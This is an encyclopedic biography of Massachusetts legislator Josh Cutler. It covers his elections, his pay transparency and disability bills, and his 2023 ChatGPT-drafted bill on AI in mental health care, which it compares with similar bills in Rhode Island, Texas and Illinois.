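# Josh Cutler: Massachusetts legislator and state labor official

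## From a family newspaper to the Massachusetts House

Josh S. Cutler is a lawyer and former newspaper editor who served as a Democrat in the Massachusetts House of Representatives from January 2013 to February 2024, for a coastal district southeast of Boston. He then became an undersecretary for labor in Governor Maura Healey's administration. Much of his work in the House dealt with labor and disability, and he became House chair of the legislature's labor committee. Outside the district, people know him mainly for a bill he filed in 2023 on artificial intelligence in mental health care, which he wrote with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

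### The Clipper, law school and town boards

Cutler earned a degree in political science from Skidmore College in 1994. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' biographies, lists him next as a legislative aide in the Massachusetts House for a year, then as an account executive at Bridgeman Communications from 1996 to 1998. The Massachusetts legislature's official profile, *Representative Josh S. Cutler*, describes Bridgeman as a high-tech public relations firm in Boston. He put himself through Suffolk University Law School at night, finishing in 2001, by which time he also had a newspaper job and a seat on a town board. He earned a master's degree in public policy, with a focus on the environment, from UMass Dartmouth in 2016 while serving in the House.

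The newspaper was the *Duxbury Clipper*, a weekly in his home town. The Library of Congress' *Duxbury Clipper (Duxbury, Mass.) 1950-Current* lists his grandfather, John H. Cutler, as publisher and May 1950 as the start date. According to the *David Cutler obituary* (2010), others at a neighbor's bridge game goaded John and Roberta Cutler into promising Duxbury a respectable newspaper, and the first issue came out nineteen days later.

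Josh Cutler was first the paper's editor and later its publisher. Vote Smart gives him both titles from 1998 to 2012, but he probably became publisher late in that period, since David S. Cutler, the founders' son, was still publisher when he died in February 2010. The family business grew during Josh Cutler's years there, as he launched new publications, bought others and brought the printing in-house. Vote Smart credits him with founding Express Newspapers and lists him as a former publisher and editor of the *Pet Gazette*.

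He practiced law on the side. From 2004 to 2006 he was a bar advocate, a private lawyer whom the state pays to represent defendants who cannot afford one. From 2015 to 2022, while serving in the House, he was a partner in a small firm, Coletta & Cutler.

His first public office was in Hull, a town farther up the coast, where he served from 1999 to 2002 as a selectman, a member of the elected board that runs a New England town between town meetings. Back in Duxbury, he joined the town's Alternative Energy Committee in 2007 and won a seat on the Planning Board, which he held from 2009 to 2013. Vote Smart lists him on the Duxbury energy committee until 2019 and on the legislature's energy committee from 2015 to 2020.

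### The Sixth Plymouth District

Massachusetts names its House districts after counties and numbers them. For most of Cutler's time in office, the Sixth Plymouth covered all of Pembroke and Hanson and five of Duxbury's precincts. Representatives serve two-year terms. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts House of Representatives 6th Plymouth District* puts the average constituency after the 2010 census at 40,998 residents.

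The seat was Republican, though not especially safe by the time Cutler ran. PD43+, the state's online election archive, lists Republican winners in all seventeen general elections from 1978 to 2010. The last Republican winner, a lawyer named Daniel Webster, took 54 percent of the vote in 2002, 52 percent in 2006 and 51 percent in 2010. No Democrat ran against him in 2004 or 2008.

Cutler challenged Webster in 2010 and lost by 500 votes, 8,804 to 9,304. He carried Duxbury and Hanson. His defeat came almost entirely from Pembroke, which Webster won by 702 votes, according to the town figures in PD43+'s *2010 State Representative General Election 6th Plymouth District*. Webster also won the part of Halifax that was still in the district, but Cutler would have lost without it.

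Two years later Webster ran again and had trouble in his own party. His was the only name printed on the Republican primary ballot, yet PD43+'s *2012 State Representative Republican Primary 6th Plymouth District* shows 1,443 votes for him, 464 write-ins for Karen Barry and 704 votes for "all others". Some of those 704 may also have been Barry's. Pembroke reported 334 votes for others and none for her, which looks like a difference in how the town recorded write-ins. Webster won the primary but then withdrew to give more time to his law practice and his family, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel Webster (Massachusetts)*. Barry took his place on the November ballot, as Ballotpedia's *Karen E. Barry* records, and Cutler beat her by 12,433 votes to 10,144. The Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Public Document No. 43*, the printed state returns, shows that he won twelve of the thirteen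 precincts and lost the other, in Duxbury, by 28 votes.

Cutler probably owed a good deal of his win to the open seat, but the returns do not show exactly how much. He had lost Pembroke to Webster by 702 votes, and in 2012 he won it by 1,562 against a replacement who had been the nominee for two months at most. But 2012 was also a presidential year, and the number of ballots in Hanson and Pembroke together rose from 11,907 to 15,466. The Republican vote in the two towns went up by 328 and Cutler's by 2,927. Some of those extra voters would surely have backed him against Webster too, and a 500-vote deficit is not much to make up. Webster had never faced a Democrat in a presidential year, so no earlier result shows how he would have done. The fairest reading is that Cutler was already within reach of the seat, and that Webster's exit turned a close race into a comfortable win.

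Cutler's victory ended a Republican run of at least 36 years in Duxbury, Hanson and Pembroke. In 1976 the three towns made up the Fifth Plymouth district, and PD43+'s *1976 State Representative General Election 5th Plymouth District* shows that they chose a Republican, Robert Gillette. By 1978 they were in the Sixth Plymouth, and Gillette won there too. The claim that Cutler was the first Democrat to hold the seat since Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War, goes too far. A Democrat, Alfred Almeida, won a district called the Sixth Plymouth in 1974 and 1976, although it covered different towns. PD43+'s *1976 State Representative General Election 6th Plymouth District* lists votes only from Plymouth and Bourne.

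His 2012 platform was moderate and local. Ballotpedia's *Josh Cutler* preserves excerpts from his campaign website under five headings: the state budget, school funding, economic development, energy and human services. There was no separate heading for labor law, which was his main subject a decade later. He wanted to abolish the per diem payments that legislators received for commuting to the State House, and promised to "drive to work on my own dime." He opposed unfunded state mandates on schools and thought decisions about schools were best made locally. He called for more help for small businesses and wanted green technology to become as important to the state's economy as health care or higher education. On human services, he wanted government to be "both cost-effective and compassionate."

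He won five more elections after that.

| Year | Opponent | Cutler's votes | Opponent's votes | Cutler's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Daniel Webster (R) | 8,804 | 9,304 | 48.6% |
| 2012 | Karen Barry (R) | 12,433 | 10,144 | 55.1% |
| 2014 | Joseph Sheehan (R) | 9,035 | 7,753 | 53.8% |
| 2016 | Vince Cogliano (R) | 15,290 | 8,582 | 64.1% |
| 2018 | none | 15,689 | – | 97.8% |
| 2020 | Tatyana Semyrog (R) | 15,986 | 11,022 | 59.1% |
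| 2022 | Kenneth Sweezey (R) | 12,163 | 9,503 | 56.1% |

The 2014 race is the best evidence that Cutler's 2012 win did not depend on high turnout. In the 2014 midterm, voters cast about 6,300 fewer ballots than two years before, and Cutler still won by 1,282 votes, though by then he was the incumbent. His largest contested win came in 2016, over a former Pembroke selectman whom he beat even in Pembroke. Joyce (2016), in *Cutler defeats Cogliano*, quoted his explanation: "the best way to keep your job is to do your job." No Republican filed in 2018, and nearly a quarter of voters left the race blank.

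The main source of his lead also shifted from Pembroke to Duxbury. In 2012 Pembroke supplied most of it and Duxbury only 319 votes. By 2020 more than half came from Duxbury, while his margin in Hanson had fallen to 513 votes, from 1,680 in 2016. The legislature then redrew the district. The new Sixth Plymouth, with 45,859 residents according to the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Sixth Plymouth State House of Representatives* (2022), took in parts of Halifax and Marshfield. PD43+'s *2022 State Representative General Election 6th Plymouth District* shows Cutler narrowly losing both Halifax and the remaining Hanson precincts, but winning Duxbury by 2,212 votes and the district by 2,660. He left partway through that term for the Healey administration, and Sweezey later won the seat.

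### Books about mobs

Cutler kept writing after he left the *Clipper*. His first book, *Mobtown Massacre: Alexander Hanson and the Baltimore Newspaper War of 1812*, came out in 2019 and is about an editor whose newspaper provoked a riot. Hanson published the *Federal Republican*, a Baltimore paper aligned with the Federalists, the party that opposed the War of 1812. The National Park Service's *Baltimore residents riot against antiwar dissenters* recounts that when the paper condemned President Madison's declaration of war in June 1812, crowds destroyed its printing press and drove Hanson out while city officials held back. Hanson and his defenders later accepted an offer of safety in the city jail, where a mob attacked them. Truett's *Alexander Contee Hanson and the Baltimore Riot of 1812* treats the episode as a failure of government to protect a free press, and reports that the attack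 badly wounded Hanson and killed one of his friends.

The subject suited a former editor and had a local connection. The town of Hanson, in Cutler's district, is named after the same man, as Seelye (2019) noted in *Cutler book traces attack on early American press*. Cutler gave the book's proceeds to local historical societies. The Baltimore City Historical Society gave him its History Scholar Award in 2020, according to Vote Smart's list.

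He researched and wrote a second book during the pandemic lockdown of spring 2020. Like the first, it is about mob violence, but it deals with the campaign against slavery, which Seelye (2022) discusses in *A story of abolition and mob violence*.

### How a Massachusetts bill becomes law

Most of Cutler's work in the House took the form of bills, which must pass through several stages in Massachusetts. When a legislator files a bill, it gets a docket number beginning with HD in the House or SD in the Senate. It gets a bill number, beginning with H. or S., when the clerk sends it to a committee. The Massachusetts General Court's list of Webster's bills, for example, shows a proposal about the Monponsett ponds as both HD.1172 and H.642. Legislators also file bills for constituents, sometimes without endorsing them, and the list marks such a bill "by request". A joint committee of House and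 Senate members, with a chair from each chamber, then holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation. A bill that costs money usually goes on to a Ways and Means committee. If a bill reaches the floor, each chamber must pass it. If the two versions differ, a conference committee of three representatives and three senators writes a single text, which both chambers must accept or reject without changes. After final votes in both chambers, the governor has ten days to sign the bill, veto it or send it back with amendments, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Legislators file several thousand bills in each two-year session, and most stop in committee. Committees often put a batch of bills into a study order, but the study rarely happens and the bills go no further that session. Others stay in Ways and Means until time runs out. In Cutler's years the practical deadline was July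 31 of the second year, when formal sessions ended. After that the chambers met only informally, and a single member's objection could block a bill. To try again, a sponsor had to refile the bill in January and start over with a new docket number.

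## Labor, pay and disability bills in the House

Cutler spent eight years in the House before he chaired a committee. His early assignments were mostly in consumer protection, energy and the environment. He moved toward disability and labor policy from 2019. The table combines the records of Vote Smart, Ballotpedia and *Legislative Committee Chairs* (2025), a list of chairs by session.

| Session | Main committee posts |
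|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Consumer Protection and Professional Licensure; Post Audit and Oversight |
| 2015–16 | Environment, Natural Resources and Agriculture; Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy; Post Audit and Oversight |
| 2017–18 | Vice chair, Community Development and Small Business; Ways and Means; Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy; Steering, Policy and Scheduling |
| 2019–20 | Vice chair, Children, Families and Persons with Disabilities; Ways and Means; Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy |
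| 2021–24 | House chair, Labor and Workforce Development (until February 2024) |

Cutler co-chaired the labor committee with Senator Patricia Jehlen of Somerville. The chairs set the hearing schedule, negotiate redrafts with sponsors and interest groups, and decide when to ask members for a vote. They can also ask for more time, and the Massachusetts General Court's list of Cutler's 2021–22 filings includes six extension orders for the committee. But only the House leadership can bring a bill to the House floor.

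Cutler filed far more labor bills after he became chair. He was a lead sponsor of two bills that went to the labor committee in 2019–20, four in 2021–22 and fifteen in 2023–24. The fifteen included bills on apprenticeship standards, a fund to help former prisoners find work, and adding bone marrow and organ donation to the state's paid family and medical leave program. His bills did not always pass while he was chair. He first filed one on the employment of youth sports referees in 2019 and had to refile it in 2021 and 2023.

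### The salary range law

His most important bill as chair became the Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act, which requires employers to tell applicants what a job pays. Lawmakers named it after Perkins, a Massachusetts native who became the first woman in a presidential cabinet as Franklin Roosevelt's labor secretary.

Cutler's effort to pass a wage transparency law took three sessions. The Massachusetts Legislature's list of his 2019–20 bills includes one on the subject, H.3963, and he filed another, H.1950, in 2021. The second bill advanced to a new draft, S.2721, in March 2022, according to the tracking service BillTrack50, but the session ended without a law. In January 2023, Cutler and Brandy Fluker Oakley, a Boston Democrat, were joint lead sponsors of H.1849, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to salary range transparency* (2023). More than 70 other legislators signed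 it, including Jehlen and Hannah Kane, a Republican who was House chair of the women legislators' caucus.

The sponsors argued that people who know the salary range for a job can bargain better, and that women and workers of color lose most from not knowing it. NBC10 Boston's *Salary transparency is focus of bill that targets gender and racial wage* cites a National Women's Law Center estimate that women in Massachusetts who worked full-time, year-round earned 86 cents for every dollar men earned. Cutler and Jehlen said in a joint statement that research showed that salary ranges were among the best tools for closing such gaps. The attorney general's office later repeated that sentence almost word for word in its guidance to employers.

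The labor committee rewrote the bill in 2023 before sending it on. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce had complained that the requirement to disclose "other compensation" was too vague and that the ban on retaliation was unclear. The redraft dropped the phrase and narrowed the ban. It also raised the threshold from 15 employees to 25 and added a second proposal, which would require larger employers to send workforce data to the state. The data proposal came from two other representatives, Christine Barber and Dave Rogers, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Wage Equity Legislation*. Cutler said every member of the committee voted for the redraft.

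Jon Hurst of the Retailers Association of Massachusetts was not satisfied and wanted to exempt every business with fewer than 100 employees, because a small shop has no personnel director or staff lawyer to keep it out of trouble. He argued that if lawmakers were worried about big public companies, they should write a law for those companies. His point about cost is fair, but such a wide exemption would have left applicants to smaller employers with no right to know the pay range. The committee set the threshold at 25 employees, and the legislature kept it.

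The House passed the bill, now H.4109, 148 to 8 on October 4, 2023. GBH's *Salary transparency in job postings would be required under new bill passed* (2023) reported that Cutler credited the Wage Equity Now coalition, which included unions, businesses and women's groups, with building momentum for it. Brooke Thomson, president of Associated Industries of Massachusetts, a leading employers' group, called it "a fantastic compromise." The Senate substituted its own text, S.2484, and passed it 38 to 1 on October 19. A week later the House rejected the substitution and sent Cutler, Fluker Oakley and Kane to a conference committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's history of the bill. The Senate sent Jehlen, Paul Feeney and Patrick O'Connor.

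Cutler resigned from the House on February 2, 2024, before the negotiation ended, and on April 11 the House named Danielle Gregoire to replace him as a conferee. The six conferees filed their agreed text, H.4890, on July 19, and Governor Healey signed it on July 31. The announcement from the Massachusetts Governor's Office, *Governor Healey Signs Wage Equity Legislation* (2024), quotes all six conferees and does not mention Cutler, who by then worked in Healey's administration.

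Cutler still deserves a large share of the credit. The pay range rules in the final law are recognizably those of the bill he and Fluker Oakley filed, and the thresholds of 25 and 100 employees come from his redraft with Jehlen. Fluker Oakley and Jehlen deserve at least as much credit, since both worked on the bill from the start of the session through the conference. Gregoire joined only for about the last three months. Feeney had sponsored a Senate bill on wage transparency that also went into the final text.

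### What employers have to do

The changes made to the bill between January 2023 and July 2024 mostly eased the pay range rules for employers, but advocates gained data reports that were not in the original bill. The right-hand column follows the conference text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to salary range transparency* (2024).

| | Bill as filed, January 2023 | Law as signed, July 2024 |
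|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose pay ranges | Employers with 15 or more employees | Employers with 25 or more employees |
| What a pay range covers | Salary, hourly wage "or other compensation" | Salary or hourly wage |
| When to disclose it | In job postings, on promotion or transfer, and on request | The same, but for transfers only if the duties change |
| Third offense | Civil citations under state labor law | Fine of up to $1,000, with citations from the fourth offense |
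| Time to fix a violation | None | Two business days, for the first two years |
| Workforce data reports | None | Employers with 100 or more employees |

The pay range rules took effect on October 29, 2025, and cover public and private employers. *Pay Transparency in Massachusetts*, guidance from the state Attorney General's Office, explains that part-time, seasonal and temporary workers count toward the 25-employee threshold. An employer must give the range it "reasonably and in good faith" expects to pay. The guidance sets no limit on the width of that range, so an employer that honestly might pay anything from $60,000 to $120,000 can post that, which would not help an applicant much.

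A first offense under the job-posting rules brings a warning, a second a fine of up to $500 and a third a fine of up to $1,000. Fourth and later offenses bring fines of $7,500 to $25,000 per violation, according to the law firm Nilan Johnson Lewis' *Massachusetts Pay Transparency Law Takes Effect in October*. All of an employer's faulty postings within 48 hours count as one offense. Only the attorney general can enforce the posting rules, and workers cannot collect triple damages as they can for unpaid wages.

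The main business groups supported the law by the time Healey signed it. Thomson said it struck the right balance without overburdening employers, and the Boston chamber thanked the legislature for its cooperation. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, also welcomed it, saying union members knew how powerful full knowledge of pay could be.

The data rules began earlier, on February 1, 2025. They apply to employers with at least 100 employees in Massachusetts that must already report their workers' race, sex and job category to the federal government. Those employers send a copy of the federal form to the secretary of the commonwealth, and the labor department publishes totals by industry. The law calls these forms "wage data reports", but the ones from private employers contain no wages because the federal agency no longer collects the form's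 pay section, known as Component 2. Massachusetts will not require that section unless the agency resumes collecting it, as JD Supra's *February 2, 2026 Deadline Approaching for Massachusetts Pay Data Reporting* (2026) explains.

This is a serious gap, given that Cutler and Jehlen had defended the data rules by arguing that "we cannot fix what we don't measure." The state can now measure who holds which kind of job in the private sector. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) found that women were 53 percent of the reported private workforce and held about a third of senior executive posts. These figures are useful, but they cannot show whether a woman and a man in the same job earn the same. The forms from state and local governments do include pay, but their top band is "$70,000 or more", and most of the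 workers reported are in it.

Many employers also appear not to have filed. The labor department's announcement, *Healey-Driscoll Administration Releases 2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), counts 1,526 private and nonprofit filings, covering about 760,000 employees, and 34 from state and local government, covering about 71,000. According to the report, those employees make up roughly 37 percent and 57 percent of the respective workforces that the federal forms cover in Massachusetts. The compliance rate for private employers is probably somewhat higher than 37 percent, since the federal count should include national companies with fewer than 100 workers in the state, which are not required to file with Massachusetts. But such companies seem unlikely to explain most of the gap. These figures cover only filing, not compliance with the posting rules, which matter more to job seekers.

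As undersecretary, Cutler has helped carry out the law. In 2025, he introduced the online version of the first year's figures to business groups in *Massachusetts Workforce Data Dashboard* and asked them for suggestions. The 2026 report's acknowledgments list him among the labor department's officials.

### Hiring people with disabilities

Cutler's other main interest as a legislator was employment for people with disabilities. He was vice chair of the committee on children, families and persons with disabilities in 2019–20, and later co-chaired the WorkAbility Subcommittee on disability employment. In 2021 he filed H.2863, which would have given employers a "WorkAbility" tax credit for wages paid to qualified employees with disabilities. He also made the case to employers in "It pays to hire people with disabilities", an article in *CommonWealth Beacon*, a Massachusetts policy magazine.

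H.2863 did not become law, but the legislature put a credit of this kind into the state budget for fiscal year 2022, and employers could claim it from the 2023 tax year. The Whitman-Hanson Express names Cutler as the credit's lead sponsor, and he filed no new version in 2023. The usual objection to hiring credits, which also applies here, is that some of the money goes to employers who would have hired the same people anyway. The number of claims alone would not show how many hires happened because of the credit.

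Several of his other disability bills made less progress. In three successive sessions he proposed insurance coverage of electronic tracking devices for people with autism or Alzheimer's disease, who may wander and get lost. He twice proposed that the Registry of Motor Vehicles offer a voluntary designation on licenses and identification cards for people with autism or an intellectual disability. In 2021 and 2023 he also filed a bill against disability discrimination in health care.

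The Arc of Greater Plymouth named Cutler legislator of the year in 2018, as did the Association of Developmental Disabilities Providers in 2020 and the Massachusetts Developmental Disabilities Council in 2021. The Disability Policy Consortium also gave him its Thomas M. Menino award for public service in 2021. The Plymouth/Bristol Central Labor Council gave him an award in 2019, two years before he became labor chair. He had earlier awards from the Massachusetts Nurses Association and a regional recycling cooperative. Groups like these reward their allies, so the awards are better evidence of whom he worked with than of how much he got done.

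### The future of work and the four-day week

In 2021 and 2022 Cutler co-chaired two study commissions, one on the state's unemployment insurance trust fund and the other on the future of work. The Future of Work Commission looked at how automation and other changes would affect the state's workers and employers. He met Lauren Jones of the Massachusetts Business Roundtable while working with her on that commission. Healey later picked Jones as labor secretary, and Cutler's first job under Jones included policy on the future of work.

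In 2023 he and Dylan Fernandes, a Democrat from Falmouth, filed H.3849, which would have let the labor department set up a pilot program for a four-day work week. On social media, Cutler described the program as voluntary. Businesses could move employees to a shorter schedule without cutting their overall pay. The bill did not become law.

A voluntary pilot avoids the most obvious objection, that the state should not dictate hours to employers who cannot lose a day's work. But it also makes the results harder to use, because the companies that sign up will mostly be those that expect a shorter week to suit them. Their success would be little evidence of how it would work in a hospital or a restaurant that has to be open on the fifth day.

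### Blockchain, the coast and light bulbs

Cutler was also an early enthusiast for blockchain, the shared digital record-keeping system behind cryptocurrencies. He co-founded the House Blockchain Technology Caucus in 2021 and chaired it with Kate Lipper-Garabedian, a Democrat from Melrose. In June 2022 they filed a bill to fund blockchain training. Their offices' announcement, *New bill promotes emerging blockchain technology industry workforce* (2022), describes a Blockchain Career Training Trust Fund that would make grants to employer groups, career centers and vocational schools, including for paid internships and apprenticeships. The labor department would also draw up a plan to match training with jobs. Cutler compared blockchain with biotechnology and renewable energy, and said Massachusetts needed workers ready for it.

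The bill, H.4922, arrived about six weeks before formal sessions ended, so it had little chance that year. The pair refiled it in 2023 as H.1851, and the Massachusetts Legislature's list for that session includes three related bills on a special commission on blockchain and cryptocurrency, a state teaching module on digital assets, and a new legal form for blockchain-based companies. The training fund never became law. The sponsors valued the state's blockchain industry at more than $12 billion, but an industry's size is a weak argument for a dedicated fund. A general training program could have paid for the same courses and moved the money elsewhere if the jobs did not appear.

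His coastal bills came more directly from his district. In 2021 he proposed grants for fishing gear that harms marine life less, a commission on state grants or cheap loans for flood-prone properties, and a center to study coastal erosion. All three failed, and he refiled them in 2023. That year he also filed a clean lighting bill, H.777, and argued in *CommonWealth Beacon* for phasing out fluorescent bulbs, which he called inefficient and toxic. Massachusetts still had no such phase-out when he left the House.

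## The mental health AI bill written with ChatGPT

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two Massachusetts legislators filed bills on AI that they had drafted with its help. Cutler filed his, on mental health care, on January 16 as HD.676, and it later became H.1974. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) lists only one petitioner besides Cutler, Vanna Howard, a Lowell Democrat who joined on February 27. Senator Barry Finegold, an Andover Democrat, filed the other bill on January 20 as SD.1827, later S.31. His bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023), names only him and Senator Adam Gomez as petitioners.

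WBZ NewsRadio reported at the time that nobody had used ChatGPT to help write legislation before. If so, Cutler was first by four days, going by the filing dates.

### How much ChatGPT wrote

"I entered a very brief query and it generated this legislation," Cutler wrote on LinkedIn, calling ChatGPT "rather amazing, and somewhat terrifying at the same time." He did not specify what percentage of the bill ChatGPT wrote or mention any editing, though CommonWealth Beacon later described the bill as co-written.

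Finegold's bill took more work. He said ChatGPT got his office 70 percent of the way, a figure that applies only to S.31. Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use* reports that he and his staff had to "nudge" the program with several prompts. It sometimes refused the request or stopped halfway through, and it could not fully format a Massachusetts law. But it also supplied ideas. It defined a key term, expanded the operating standards for AI models and clarified how companies would register, according to Finegold's spokesperson in Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*. It also added an unprompted disclaimer that blamed any errors on the human authors, according to Finegold's office in Axios' *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023).

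H.1974 has no disclaimer, but its text is consistent with Cutler's account of drafting it quickly. Its examples of AI include "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT that way, and a lawyer would have little reason to put the phrase in a mental health statute. Two of the bill's clauses largely repeat each other, and its penalties section has a paragraph (a) but no (b). Human drafters make such mistakes too, so these are only weak evidence that the text was lightly edited.

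### What the bill required

The bill would have added a section to Chapter 123 of the General Laws, which covers mental health. Its stated purpose was to keep patients safe "while also allowing for the responsible use of AI."

The bill defined AI as "any technology that can simulate human intelligence." That is broad enough to include software that transcribes a session or drafts a therapist's notes, and the bill made no exception for office work. Most of its duties applied to professionals who provided services "through the use of AI," and it is unclear whether that would have included a therapist who used a transcription tool.

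The bill required any licensed professional who wanted to provide services this way to first get approval from the relevant licensing board. It gave the boards no standard for deciding and no deadline, and it did not specify whether a board would be approving the professional, the product or each new use of it. Psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers answer to different boards, so one board could have approved a chatbot that another rejected.

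The bill required the AI system to be designed to "prioritize the safety and well-being" of patients, and a licensed professional to monitor it continuously. It did not define "continuously", so it was unclear how strict the monitoring had to be. A chatbot would have saved hardly any time if a professional had to follow every conversation as it happened, but if a weekly review of transcripts was enough, days might have passed before anyone noticed that a patient had mentioned suicide.

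The rules on telling patients were clearer. The bill required professionals to disclose the use of AI in advance, obtain informed consent and offer the option of treatment from a licensed professional. That option presumably meant treatment by a person instead of a machine, since the patient of a licensed professional already has one. The bill contained no clause on records or data, so privacy would have depended on existing confidentiality rules, although *CommonWealth Beacon* wrote that the bill would protect patients' privacy as well as their choice.

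The bill's only penalty was discipline by the licensing board. It set no fines, gave the attorney general no role and created no new right for patients to sue. Board discipline is a serious threat to psychologists, who can lose their licenses and livelihoods, but not to companies that never had a license.

### A psychologist and an app

H.1974 plainly covers a licensed psychologist who gives patients a chatbot to talk to between sessions. The psychologist would need the board's approval and would have to monitor the chatbot, tell patients about it, and get their consent before they used it. A psychologist who skipped any of these steps would risk discipline.

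In early 2023, the founder of the emotional support chat service Koko announced that about 4,000 people had received responses written at least partly by a GPT chatbot. Academics and legal experts were angry that Koko had not disclosed the AI's full role. *CommonWealth Beacon* cited the episode as a reason Cutler's disclosure rule was timely.

H.1974 would probably not have applied to an app like Koko if no licensed professional was involved. The duties to get approval, inform patients and obtain consent all fall on licensed professionals. The clause on safety and monitoring is broader and covers "any AI system used to provide mental health services", but the bill defines those services as ones that a licensed professional provides, so an app without one does not provide them. A court might have read the clause more broadly, but no licensing board could have disciplined the company.

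The bill's main weakness is that a careful psychologist would have faced an approval process, while a startup with no clinicians could have carried on as before. In Cutler's defense, *CommonWealth Beacon* described the bill as preparation for AI's arrival in licensed care, and licensing boards already existed to regulate that care. But people in early 2023 were probably more likely to use a chatbot in an app than in a psychologist's office.

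Finegold's bill applied to companies that run generative AI models with at least one billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. These companies would have to register with the attorney general, describe each model's training data and intended use, and carry out regular risk assessments. They would also have to put a watermark in all generated text or give users some other way to check where it came from. The attorney general would keep a public registry and could sue under the state's consumer protection law.

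S.31 would probably have covered the company behind Koko's chatbot and might have let a suspicious user check whether a message came from a machine, but it would not have required Koko to tell anyone. Although both bills dealt with disclosure in some form, neither clearly required a mental health app without clinicians to tell its users that AI was writing to them.

### "Gee whiz"

Cutler knew that the use of ChatGPT had drawn attention to his bill. He told *CommonWealth Beacon* that this part was "kind of a 'gee whiz shiny object' kind of thing" and that the bill itself was more substantive. He chose behavioral health as a starting point and hoped legislators would go on to "really take a look at AI in all facets of policy."

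Cutler argued for acting early because government had not always kept ahead of the internet. He wanted "some basic guardrails in place" before AI spread further into medicine. Finegold made a similar argument, citing Facebook as an example of what happens when legislators wait. Cutler also stressed that his bill would not stop anyone from using AI. He called himself "a technology guy" and open-minded, which fits the blockchain bills he was filing in the same years.

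Cutler described practical worries about safeguards and keeping up with new technology. He called software that could write a bill from a short request "somewhat terrifying," but it would be a stretch to read that as a view on catastrophic risks from AI.

The gimmick worked as publicity, but it may have weakened the bill. Anyone who had started from the Koko case would have asked early on whether the rules applied to Koko. A very brief prompt about mental health services seems to have produced a bill about licensed professionals, and the text he filed still had that gap.

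### One hearing, then a study order

H.1974 went to the joint committee on mental health, substance use and recovery. The committee scheduled a hearing on June 28, 2023, then cancelled it and rescheduled it the next day for July 10. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Mental Health, Substance Use and Recovery* (2023) records that the July 10 hearing lasted two hours and twenty minutes and covered ten bills, including another of Cutler's, on the behavioral health workforce.

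Nearly eleven months later, on June 6, 2024, the committee put H.1974 into a study order, H.4712, which effectively ended its chances for the session. The Massachusetts Legislature's *matters before the joint committee on mental health, substance use and recovery* (2024) lists thirty House bills in the order, three of them Cutler's. The order included four of the seven House bills from the July hearing, so the AI bill's outcome was not unusual. The committee's report was due by the end of 2024, but in mid-November the order was still with the House Rules committee.

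Cutler, the bill's main sponsor, had left the House four months before the study order, though Howard was still there. Cutler might have pushed for a redraft if he had stayed, but his two other bills in the order, which had nothing to do with ChatGPT, also stalled.

### A copy in Rhode Island

On April 19, 2023, five Rhode Island representatives introduced H 6285, which is H.1974 with small changes. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Businesses and Professions* (2023) has the same definition of AI, including the odd reference to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rules on board approval, monitoring, disclosure, consent and discipline follow in the same order and almost the same words. The Rhode Island version drops the purpose clause, puts the definitions in alphabetical order and changes "must" to "shall".

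The Rhode Island sponsors almost certainly copied Cutler's text, which had been on file for three months by then. ChatGPT's answers vary from one request to the next, so two legislators making similar requests would be very unlikely to get bills that matched this closely throughout. Like Cutler's bill, theirs had the weakness of covering only licensed professionals.

Jacey Jetton, a Republican, and Josey Garcia, a Democrat, sponsored a Texas bill, HB 4695, whose text was not based on Cutler's. It got no further than its referral to the public health committee on March 22, 2023, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2023). Like H.1974, it required disclosure and informed consent, but it otherwise worked quite differently. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the provision of artificial intelligence mental health services* would have had a state commission approve each application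 after tests had shown it to be competent and safe, and publish the results. Until then, only people who had agreed to be testers could use the application.

The Texas bill was better than Cutler's on both of his weak points. It applied to any "person" who provided AI mental health services, with or without a license, so it would probably have covered Koko. Where Cutler wrote "continuously monitored", the Texas bill required the professional to be available at all times, review a patient's progress and step in if the patient threatened self-harm or reported child abuse. But its approval process was much heavier, and a small developer might never have got through it. HB 1265, a new version for the Texas Legislature's 2025 session, had the same approval scheme.

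### What states enacted instead

Illinois went further than either bill. HB 1806 became law on August 1, 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for office work and support tasks such as keeping notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. If AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent.

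| | H.1974 (Massachusetts, 2023) | HB 4695 (Texas, 2023) | HB 1806 (Illinois, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Study order | Died in committee | Law |
| Psychologist's chatbot that counsels patients | Allowed with board approval, monitoring and consent | Allowed with state approval of the app and consent | Not allowed |
| Therapy app with no licensed professional | Apparently not covered | Not allowed | Not allowed |
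| Penalty | Discipline by licensing board | Discipline under licensing laws, even for the unlicensed | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation |

Illinois therefore bans both the psychologist's chatbot, which Cutler's bill would have allowed, and the therapy app, which his bill did not cover. Koko might still argue that it offers peer support, which the Illinois law exempts. But the exemption is for people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, which a chatbot does not have.

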